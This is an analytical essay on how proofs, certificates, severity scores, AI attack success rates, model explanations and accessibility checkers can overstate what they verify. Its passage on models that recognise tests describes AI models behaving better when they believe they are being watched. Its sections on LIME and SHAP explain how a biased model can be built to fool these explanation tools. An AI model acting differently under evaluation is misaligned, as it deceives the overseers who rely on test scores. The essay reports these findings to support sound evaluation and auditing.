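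| Block model to logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks |
| Logic gates to physical chip | No proof is possible. Two firms made prototypes by different processes, as a safeguard against manufacturing errors. |

Even the completed proof covered less than a buyer might think. Both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not show that the chip adds correctly. The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip.

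Marketing of VIPER began before the proof was finished. Promotional material said the chip came with "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Another advertisement said the gate-level design had been proven to conform, which Cohn said could be called a false claim. NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a Texan firm, which concluded that the developers had simulated VIPER intensively and checked it informally but had not formally verified it. The firm was a potential rival because it was developing its own verified chip, but John Cullyer, who had led the VIPER team, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft of the review.

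Charter Technologies, a small English company, had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry and sold few products. In January 1991 it brought a High Court case against the ministry, and one of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by claiming to have a proof. The ministry contested this. According to Cohn's references, Charter had also made the claim in its own sales brochure. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

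Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, later defended the use of the word "proof". He argued that if only fully formal derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven, and that the social process that satisfies mathematicians should satisfy engineers. De Millo and colleagues had used the same account of mathematics to attack program proofs. Thomas is right about ordinary mathematics, but the advertisements did not meet the standard of VIPER's own designers, who, Cohn reports, understood "verification" to mean a complete formal proof.

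The dispute was about a compliance claim that did not state which parts of the design the evidence covered. Nobody had found a fault in the chips. Cohn wanted anyone who calls a device "verified" to state the levels of description involved, the features left out and the operating conditions assumed. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, warns that commerce and regulation both tempt specialists to claim more certainty than they have.

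### What a proof can rule out

Proofs are useful because testing every case can take too long. A chip like VIPER may have to add any of 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years, whereas one proof can cover every pair.

Chong, Guttman and colleagues (2016), in *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security*, make the same argument about attacks. A defender who fixes known attacks one at a time is always reacting to the latest. A proof can exclude a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of, if the model's assumptions hold. They call formal methods the only reliable way to achieve security and privacy. Given VIPER and WPA2, this seems too strong unless "formal methods" includes checking the assumptions, but no amount of testing gives the same coverage as a proof.

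One cited success of formal proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its code does what its specification says. This rules out common programming errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. The developers also publish their assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly. A critic can therefore challenge a particular assumption, which VIPER's customers could not easily do from an advertisement.

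### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

Proofs have taken a lot of work. Cullyer proved VIPER's first link with pencil and paper in three weeks, while Cohn's machine-checked proof took six months. AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2025 and 2026, which reduces this work. A checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so developers don't need to trust the AI that produced it, but they still have to decide what to prove.

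A poor choice of formula to express security can make a proof worthless. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), Lipton recalls a man who had a formula that was meant to express the security of his operating system. Lipton showed him that the formula was true of every function, so proving it would reveal nothing about the system. An AI could prove such a formula quickly, and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

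*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it can be to write a good specification even for a familiar activity. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who overtake should return to the left as soon as they can without cutting in. People learning to drive find out what this means from an instructor and many examples, but a self-driving car needs a precise rule, so someone has to choose the distances and speeds.

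People may also want different things from a secure system. Chong and colleagues say that no single set of security guarantees is right for every system, and that people who want to keep information private can conflict with organisations that want to use it. An employer might consider its email system secure because managers can inspect every message, while staff consider it insecure for the same reason. A proof can show that a system follows either policy.

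### People outside the proof

Security proofs can fall into the framing trap because they usually cover only one part of a larger system. Cohn lists staff training, administration and group behaviour among the things outside VIPER's proof. She guessed, while saying this was not an expert opinion, that the correctness of an abstract design contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems.

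*Actor-network procedures* (Pavlovic and Meadows, 2011) says that most security breaches happen through social engineering (manipulating people) and through interactions between communication channels. Technical research had treated social engineering as a marginal subject. If a caller persuades an employee to read out a login code, every theorem about the encryption can remain true. The paper proposes a formal model in which people and their devices are part of the network, and uses it to analyse a type of two-factor login. Such a model can show which steps a person must carry out for the login to be secure, but not whether the person will carry them out.

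Institutions affect what anyone checks. *Falling through the KRACKs* puts much of the blame for the Wi-Fi flaw on the IEEE, which wrote the standard in private meetings and made it hard for independent researchers to get a copy. An IEEE programme gave researchers free access, but only six months after publication, by which time manufacturers had typically built the standard into their products.

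## Security: certificates, checklists and test scores

Organisations that buy software ask the seller for a certificate, work through a checklist or compare test scores, and few see a proof about the software. Certificates, checklists and test scores are hard to check against actual security, because insecure software may not have been breached yet.

A breach shows that a system was insecure, but a month without a known breach may mean that the defences held, that nobody attacked, or that an attack succeeded and nobody noticed. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a breach each month and would notice every one. It would still have about a 29 percent chance of going two years without a breach. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk can change as attackers find new flaws and switch targets.

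### Claims that no evidence could refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley 2016) draws a stronger conclusion from this asymmetry, that observation can never refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. To refute the claim that a secure password needs at least eight characters, someone would have to find a shorter password that no attacker will ever guess, and no observation can establish that. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of the rule can reply that the attack has not happened yet.

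People can observe that a system has failed to avoid bad outcomes, but never that it will avoid them. A claim that some condition is necessary for security therefore cannot be refuted, because the only counterexample would be a secure system that does not meet the condition, and nobody can identify one. A claim that a condition is sufficient for security can be refuted by a single successful attack on a system that meets it.

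Herley considers several ways to make security claims testable. An organisation could define security as meeting a list of goals. Anyone could check whether it had met them, but the claim that those goals are necessary to avoid harm would remain untestable. A proof does not solve this problem either, because it depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what attackers can do. A successful attack can show that attackers are more capable than the model assumes, but no observation can show that they are less capable.

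A more modest claim is that a measure improves security without being necessary. But if people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can say that it is a backup that has not yet been needed, that attackers found an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. Suppose the attack hits one in a million users without the measure each year, and the measure halves that risk. Among ten million users with the measure and ten million without, one would expect 5 victims and 10 in a year. Even if the measure did nothing, 15 victims would be split at least that unevenly between the two groups about 30 percent of the time.

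As a result, measures are added to the checklist after new attacks, but none are removed on the basis of evidence. Herley gives the example of a person who follows the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts. If each password has 40 bits, this person has to remember 4,525 random bits, including which password goes with which account. That is equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

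He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and outcomes are the same with and without the measure, the claim was wrong.

### How far the argument reaches

Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, agrees that no guarantee about a real system is final but thinks guarantees can still improve. He compares security tools to a fishing net that some fish will always slip through. Each flaw that gets through should lead researchers to repair both the system and the method that missed it. For example, researchers proved that the seL4 operating system core keeps information confidential, but the Spectre attack later got around the proof by exploiting small differences in timing. The developers then knew they also had to rule out such differences.

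Böhme's method is a good answer to despair about finding sufficient conditions for security, but it mostly doesn't address Herley's complaint about necessary ones. It adds protections in response to successful attacks, which never give a reason to remove one.

A reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) objects that security is a matter of degree, so we should ask how secure something is and against whom. Herley's paper covers degrees too, but asking "against whom" points towards his own remedy, because someone can test a claim such as "harder for a thief with a stolen password to enter".

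Organisations do sometimes drop a security measure. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised against making people change their passwords on a schedule, partly because people respond with predictable variations of the old password, and its 2025 guidelines prohibit the practice. NIST judged that scheduled changes did more harm than good. This claim is weaker than saying the changes were unnecessary in Herley's strict sense, which nobody had shown, but it is more useful.

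### What a SOC 2 report attests

Many US businesses will not buy software unless the seller has a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect its systems and data. The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body. They cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type I report assesses how the controls are designed on a given date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

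The seller describes its own system and controls, so two clean reports may cover very different protections. The criteria have more detailed "points of focus", but a company's controls do not have to address every one, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor judge whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

Suppose a payroll company has a security control that requires managers to review access to its customer database every quarter. An auditor examines the review records and finds that the reviews took place. A clean opinion supports the claim that this control worked during the audit period. It does not cover a second database that the company left out of the report, a flaw that no control addresses, or anything that happens after the period ends.

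### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits. In March 2026, the anonymous article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by someone at a customer company, alleged that the company faked compliance. It said Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote auditors' tests and conclusions before anyone had independently reviewed the evidence. It also said that more than 99 percent of customers over six months went through two audit firms, and that these firms approved the results without real checks.

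The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet linked to hundreds of reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had word-for-word identical auditor conclusions, with the same word missing from one sentence.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. The company says it does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It says overlap between reports is normal because many customers adopt the same standard controls, and that its prepared documents are templates for customers to edit. A later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign. The company also said it "fell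 short of the standard we hold ourselves to", offered free repeat audits, dropped some audit firms and halted automation that interacted with audits.

Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, since an auditor can do honest work and paste the result into a template. The identical conclusions are harder to explain, because an auditor who finds a serious failure has to qualify the opinion, which changes the wording. If honest auditors qualified even 2 percent of opinions, the chance of finding none among 259 reports would be about 0.5 percent. However, companies often fix problems before an auditor finishes, so the true rate could be below 2 percent. The most serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the review. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers would test this better than any comparison of texts.

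In April, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. In late May, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) described the allegations as still unproven. Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2.

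The AICPA has addressed the general problem without naming Delve. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) explains that audits fail professional standards when their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients instead of designed around each client's risks. The AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that one audit file is often not enough to reveal this. If they see warning signs, they may compare about five.

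In October 2026 the AICPA also proposed new SOC 2 criteria. Umesh reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed, and add points on AI, such as data poisoning and model monitoring. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027. Better criteria would change what auditors look for, but a copied conclusion could satisfy them just as easily.

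### A true certificate that misleads

If the allegations about Delve are right, its customers hold false certificates. An accurate certificate can also mislead. In September 2013, assessors certified that the US retailer Target met the payment-card industry's security standard. Within about three months, attackers had stolen the details of some 40 million payment cards. They got in with login details taken from a heating and refrigeration contractor. Staff of a US Senate committee later reported that Target had apparently failed to respond to warnings from its security software.

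The assessors may have described Target correctly on the day they certified it, but protecting its customers in December depended on a contractor's security and on whether staff acted on warnings.

Verizon, which investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years fully met the standard when attackers broke in. Defenders of the standard can cite this, but Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies still fully met the standard less than a year after passing, so most companies that had not been breached would have failed too. Investigators also look much harder for failures after a breach. If they can always find one, no breach will ever count against the standard, which is Herley's problem.

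### Severity scores for software flaws

Companies learn of far more software flaws than they can fix at once, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide which to fix first. It scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst picks from set answers to questions about the flaw, and each answer has a number. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

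exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The other letters stand for how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a victim has to do something. The score is zero if there is no impact; otherwise it is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

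Suppose a flaw exposes all of a system's data but does not let anyone alter or interrupt anything. Its impact is 3.6. If anyone on the internet can easily exploit it, its exploitability is 3.9 and its score is 7.5, or "high". If the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, P, the factor for required privileges, falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 6.5, or "medium".

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that nobody had adequately justified this formula. "None", "low" and "high" are ranks, and multiplying ranks as if they were measured quantities gives a precise number without a clear meaning. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with experts' rankings of groups of flaws. The scores are also unreliable. When Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rate flaws they had rated before, 68 percent gave different severity ratings.

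The larger criticism is that many rules use the base score directly, although organisations can adjust it for their own circumstances. Under the payment-card standard, for example, a company generally fails an external scan if any flaw scores 4.0 or more. The base score describes how bad a flaw is in general, so it is the same on an empty test machine as on a server holding a hospital's patient records.

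FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, also runs a system that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. FIRST compared the two as ways to choose what to fix, using 139,473 known flaws, of which attackers exploited 3,852 during October 2023.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Of these, exploited | Positive predictive value | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
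| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4% | 82% |
| Estimated chance of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65% | 63% |

The CVSS rule creates over 20 times as much work but misses about half as many exploited flaws. A small company might sensibly choose the other rule, while a hospital might not accept the extra misses. The comparison counts only detected exploitation, so neither rule's true coverage is known.

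### Attack success rates for AI models

Developers of AI models often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a model to do something it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are not meaningful. Testers may use different attacks, count attempts differently or define success differently.

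An attack's measured success rate can change greatly with the number of attempts allowed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, on one outside benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. A competitor with a weaker model could look safer by reporting only single-attempt results. Readers also cannot calculate the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99 percent of the time, rather than the reported 63 percent.

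The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the judge that decides which ones succeeded, which is often another AI model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks on a model truly succeed. A judge that correctly classifies 90 percent of the successes but also counts 10 percent of the failures as successes gives a total of 180, or 18 percent. For the same model, a stricter judge that catches 70 percent of the successes and miscounts 1 percent of the failures gives 79, or about 8 percent.

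A low attack success rate may also reflect weak attacks. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers claimed that their defences were sufficient, so one good test could refute each claim.

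### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a chip, may behave differently when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 10 percent of the other 20 percent, so the measured rate is 2 percent. The rate in real use is 10 percent, five times as high, if the model never mistakes real use for a test.

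A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would in real use. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. Misbehaviour rose in some of the tests, which suggests that the original scores made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. More realistic tests help, but a developer cannot be sure that a test is realistic enough to keep the next model from recognising it. Records of real use avoid this problem, although they reveal a failure only after it has happened.

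### Controls that do reduce incidents

Security measures can still be useful, and their effects can sometimes be measured. In 2023 Microsoft researchers compared business accounts with and without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They estimated that it cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall and by 98.6 percent among accounts whose passwords had leaked. The second estimate is close to what Herley asked for, because the researchers specified the condition under which the measure should help and could have found that it had no effect.

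Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' answers about their security controls with their later insurance claims. In 2023 it reported that companies that hardened their systems, for example by applying secure settings, were about 5.6 times less likely to have an incident. The figure for multi-factor authentication was only 1.4. This does not contradict Microsoft's result, because Microsoft counted compromised accounts, not incidents across whole companies. An attacker who fails to log in to one account may enter the company another way.

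Even a basic certificate may have some value. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Organisations that choose to get certified are probably more careful in other ways too, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. A fairer comparison would follow similar companies before and after they adopt the controls, and insurers hold much of the necessary data.

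## Transparency and accessibility: explanations and automated checks

Insurers can compare a company's security controls with the insurance claims it later files. Accessibility, which means that people with disabilities can use a product, can be checked more directly. A blind customer can test a restaurant's website by trying to book a table. Transparency is harder to check. A bank may explain why its model refused a loan, but the applicant has no independent record of the model's decision process to compare with the explanation.

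### How LIME and SHAP explain a decision

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining models too complex for anyone to follow. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the procedure the two share:

1. Make many altered copies of one person's record, for example with a different age or income.
2. Get the model's decision on each copy.
3. Fit a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of the features, that reproduces those decisions as closely as possible.
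4. Report the weights as each feature's contribution to the decision.

If f is the model and g the simple formula, the method looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g).

The sum covers all the copies x′. The factor π is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω is a penalty for complicated formulas. LIME sets π and Ω by rule of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

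The explanation therefore describes g, a simpler model that only approximates the real one. Researchers often score such approximations by fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models give the same decision.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still mislead. Suppose a model approves 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A simple version of the model that refuses 50 of those men and approves 50 more women has no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 90 percent. With two groups of equal size, a simple version can show no gap when the model's gap is d and still have a fidelity of 1 − d/2.

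### Innocent explanations for biased models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could exploit that room. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a model, and looks for the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules.

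A larger β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many lists, and a dishonest company could choose the most presentable one. This resembles discrimination-hacking, except that the company selects an explanation instead of a test result. The researchers tested the program on census records of 32,561 people and on ProPublica's data on 6,167 defendants. They report that the program systematically found rules that closely matched the original models and were considerably less unfair.

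An auditor who can query the model could expose this trick by running LIME or SHAP herself instead of relying on the company's explanation, but Slack and colleagues designed an attack that fools those tools too. LIME makes altered copies of a record by adding random noise, so a copied defendant might have minus 0.4 previous arrests. The researchers trained a detector to tell such copies from real records. They then built a model that based its predictions on race or sex alone for real people, and on an unrelated feature for anything that looked like a copy.

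Slack and colleagues tried the attack on data about 6,172 defendants from COMPAS, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, keeping a tenth of each data set for testing. The hidden rule was as discriminatory as possible. In the COMPAS test, it gave every Black defendant one prediction and everyone else the other, for an impact ratio of 0. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important for any test case.

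These 2019 experiments show that such deception is possible, but not that any company has practised it. The second attack depends on the copies looking unrealistic, so a method that made more realistic copies should be harder to fool. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS experiment to look for one.

An auditor who has the model's decisions on real people can more simply compare selection rates by race. An impact ratio of 0 would be obvious, so in this case a crude fairness metric detects bias that a sophisticated explanation conceals. The auditor needs to know each person's race, however, and New York's hiring auditors often did not.

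### What an explanation is for

Even an honest, high-fidelity explanation may be useless to the person who gets it. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) say that researchers lack good ways to measure how well explanations work in practice. People want explanations for different purposes. An engineer wants to find faults in a model. A US lender has to explain a refusal of credit in an adverse action notice, a requirement that regulations justify as a way to prevent discrimination. The applicant may want to use the explanation to contest the decision.

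Suppose a lender's model approves people who earn at least $30,000 and owe at most $10,000, and it refuses a woman who earns $28,000 and owes $12,000. One possible explanation is that the lender refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000. For a single decision, Aïvodji and colleagues score fidelity as 1 if the explanation gives the same result as the model and 0 otherwise, so this explanation scores 1. It is true but incomplete as a notice, because if she gets a raise to $32,000 and applies again, the model will refuse her because of her debt.

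To contest the refusal, she also needs to see the figures the lender used, since its record of her income may be wrong. The lender's explanation can get a perfect fidelity score without showing her those figures. The engineer needs to see how the model behaves across many applicants, including unusual ones.

Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing would not fix this. Datta and colleagues cite research in which data scientists trusted faulty models too much, partly because the explanations matched what they already believed.

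### What automated checkers find

The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a widely accepted standard for web accessibility. The guidelines consist of testable requirements called success criteria. For example, people must be able to operate a page with a keyboard alone, and images need a text alternative that screen reader software can read aloud. The criteria have three levels: A, AA and AAA. Level AA, the usual legal benchmark, requires a site to meet every applicable criterion at levels A and AA. Version 2.1 has 50 criteria at those two levels.

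Automated checkers test a page against some of the accessibility criteria. They can easily find an image with no text alternative, but checking whether a text alternative describes its image is much harder.

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared axe-core, a common checker, with expert audits of 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms. It also tested AI agents that press keys, open menus and look at the results. Each case in the table is one page where the experts reported a failure of one criterion.

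| Criterion | Cases in expert audits | Found by axe-core | Found by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and roles of controls | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Structure of the page | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Text alternatives | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Keyboard operation | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Order of keyboard focus | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Keyboard traps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All 15 criteria with reported failures | 78 | 28 | 67 |

The checker found 36 percent of the failures reported in the audits, and the agents found 86 percent. But 90 percent of the checker's findings matched the audits, compared with 56 percent of the agents'. Some of the agents' apparent false alarms may be real failures, because the researchers counted a criterion as met whenever the experts had reported no problem. If all 27 alarms that the researchers marked as possible discoveries were real, 78 percent of the agents' findings would be correct. The agents' developers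 had also refined them on many of the same pages, which gave the agents an advantage.

An older test of automated checkers had a similar result. For *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017), a UK government team built a page with 143 deliberate accessibility barriers and ran ten checkers on it. The best checker found 37 percent of the barriers, or 41 percent counting prompts to inspect something by hand, and all ten missed the same 29 percent. One reader objected that the results were probably too favourable because the page had no date pickers or similar components, which checkers handle badly.

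Other estimates differ partly because some count failures and others count criteria. *Flow-A11y* (2026) reports that checkers reliably detect about 30 to 57 percent of actual WCAG failures, while *InterA11y* (2026) cites a finding that widely used checkers together covered only a sixth of the criteria. Both can be true because a few easily detected failures are very common. When WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group, scanned a million home pages, low-contrast text made up more than half of the 51 errors on the average page.

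Automated accessibility checkers are much better at showing that a site fails than that it passes. WebAIM warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of detected errors per home page rose to 56.1 in 2026, and Ott's *This Still Not for Everyone* reports that 95.9 percent of the home pages tested had at least one detected failure. Most of these sites therefore fail even the part of the standard that software can test.

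### Letting users try

Meeting every criterion would not guarantee access either. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites a study in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered. *ScreenAudit* (2025) reports that blind and partially sighted people encountered 40 types of problem on mobile sites and apps, and that checkers detected four of them. If a checker finds about a third of WCAG failures and WCAG covers half of users' problems, a clean scan rules out only about a sixth of those problems. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different sites and versions of the guidelines.

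Both studies could measure how far the guidelines fell short because they could compare them with what happened when disabled people used the sites. Fairness has no equally clear test. A customer who cannot get past a search box with her keyboard knows that she is stuck, but a rejected job applicant cannot tell from the rejection whether it was fair.

User tests need enough people, though. If a site blocks one in five blind customers, there is still about a one-in-three chance that five blind testers will all succeed. Those testers would also not reveal barriers for people with other disabilities. Someone also has to choose the tasks, and completing them is not enough, since few people would call a site accessible if a tester needed 40 minutes to order a meal.

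### The accessiBe case

A company called accessiBe sold a much easier route to compliance, a plug-in called accessWidget. The plug-in is an overlay, which modifies a page for the visitor without permanently changing the site's code. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that one line of code would meet 30 percent of WCAG's requirements immediately and that AI would take care of the other 70 percent within 48 hours. The standard plan cost $490 a year.

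The FTC alleged that manual testing found Level A and AA failures on sites that used accessiBe's plug-in. A keyboard trap stopped people from changing the month in a reservation form. A screen reader read the down payment in a mortgage calculator as "text" instead of 20 percent. An image of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate had the description "cooked food on green ceramic plate", which would pass an automated check that only detects missing text. The company's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they tested. The FTC also accused accessiBe of paying for reviews that looked independent, including $1,900 for one.

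Disabled people helped bring about the case. The FTC did not publish the names of those who had complained, but *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (Feingold, 2025) identifies one as Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and author. Feingold, a disability rights lawyer, told the FTC that she had heard from countless blind people whom overlays had kept out of websites, and that accessiBe's products interfered with tools blind people already used. The National Federation of the Blind supported the settlement during the public comment period (FTC, 2025).

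The claim was unusually easy to contest. It covered any website, so a single keyboard trap could refute it, and anyone could visit the sites to look for one. The applicants suing Workday, by contrast, need records that other companies hold.

The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2025 after a 5–0 vote, and the FTC approved it 3–0 in April. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, has these main terms:

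- accessiBe must pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds.
- It may not claim that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, or keep it compliant, without competent and reliable evidence.
- Before customers pay, it must tell them that the product does not fix barriers on other companies' domains that do not use it.
- It must disclose its connections with people who endorse its products.

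The order lasts at least 20 years. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In its response, the company said it disagreed with them and had settled to avoid a lengthy legal process. It also said the complaint had not challenged its technology's ability to make websites compliant. That claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint's long list of failures on sites that used the technology.

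The case was about advertising, so the order does not require accessiBe's customers to repair their sites. Feingold cites a count of more than 1,000 companies that were sued over accessibility in 2024 while using such a widget. The widgets did not prevent lawsuits against these companies, though the count does not show that widgets attract them.

### Three kinds of conflict

Datta and colleagues argue that formal proxies for fairness, privacy and transparency conflict with other proxies for the same value, with proxies for different values, and with the setting in which people use a system. They call the field's reliance on such proxies "fundamentally misguided". They do not discuss accessibility, so it is a useful test of how far their argument extends.

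Two goals of transparency conflict in the formula behind LIME and SHAP, because a simpler explanation is usually less accurate. A completely faithful explanation would be as complicated as the model. Organisations can sometimes avoid this conflict by using a model simple enough to read, an option Datta and colleagues recommend considering more often. The goals of accessibility conflict much less with each other. Designers can generally meet the Level A and AA criteria together, but some content cannot meet every AAA criterion, so the World Wide Web Consortium advises against requiring Level AAA for whole sites.

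Conflicts between values are easier to find. Besides the conflict between privacy and fairness, Datta and colleagues cite attacks that use a model's explanations to work out whose data it was trained on. They also cite evidence that explanations work better for some groups than for others.

Privacy can get in the way of accessibility too. A reader who builds tools for disabled computer users commented on WebAIM's article that cookie consent pop-ups are a barrier on almost every new site, because some people need 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer and click a button. WebAIM's 2025 scan did not reveal this barrier, and sites with common consent tools had fewer detected errors than average. The conflict comes from the design of the pop-ups. The reader suggests letting people set their preference once in the browser, which would serve both privacy and accessibility.

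The setting matters more for explanations than for accessibility. An explanation that helps an engineer may be no use to a loan applicant, so a single score for explanations makes little sense. Keyboard access matters on both a bank's website and a restaurant's, so a general standard for it is reasonable. Datta and colleagues' verdict is therefore too harsh for WCAG, as long as the people applying the standard check everything the customer has to use. The FTC described sites that sent customers to another company's pages to pay or book. The plug-in was not running on those pages, and some disabled customers could not finish.
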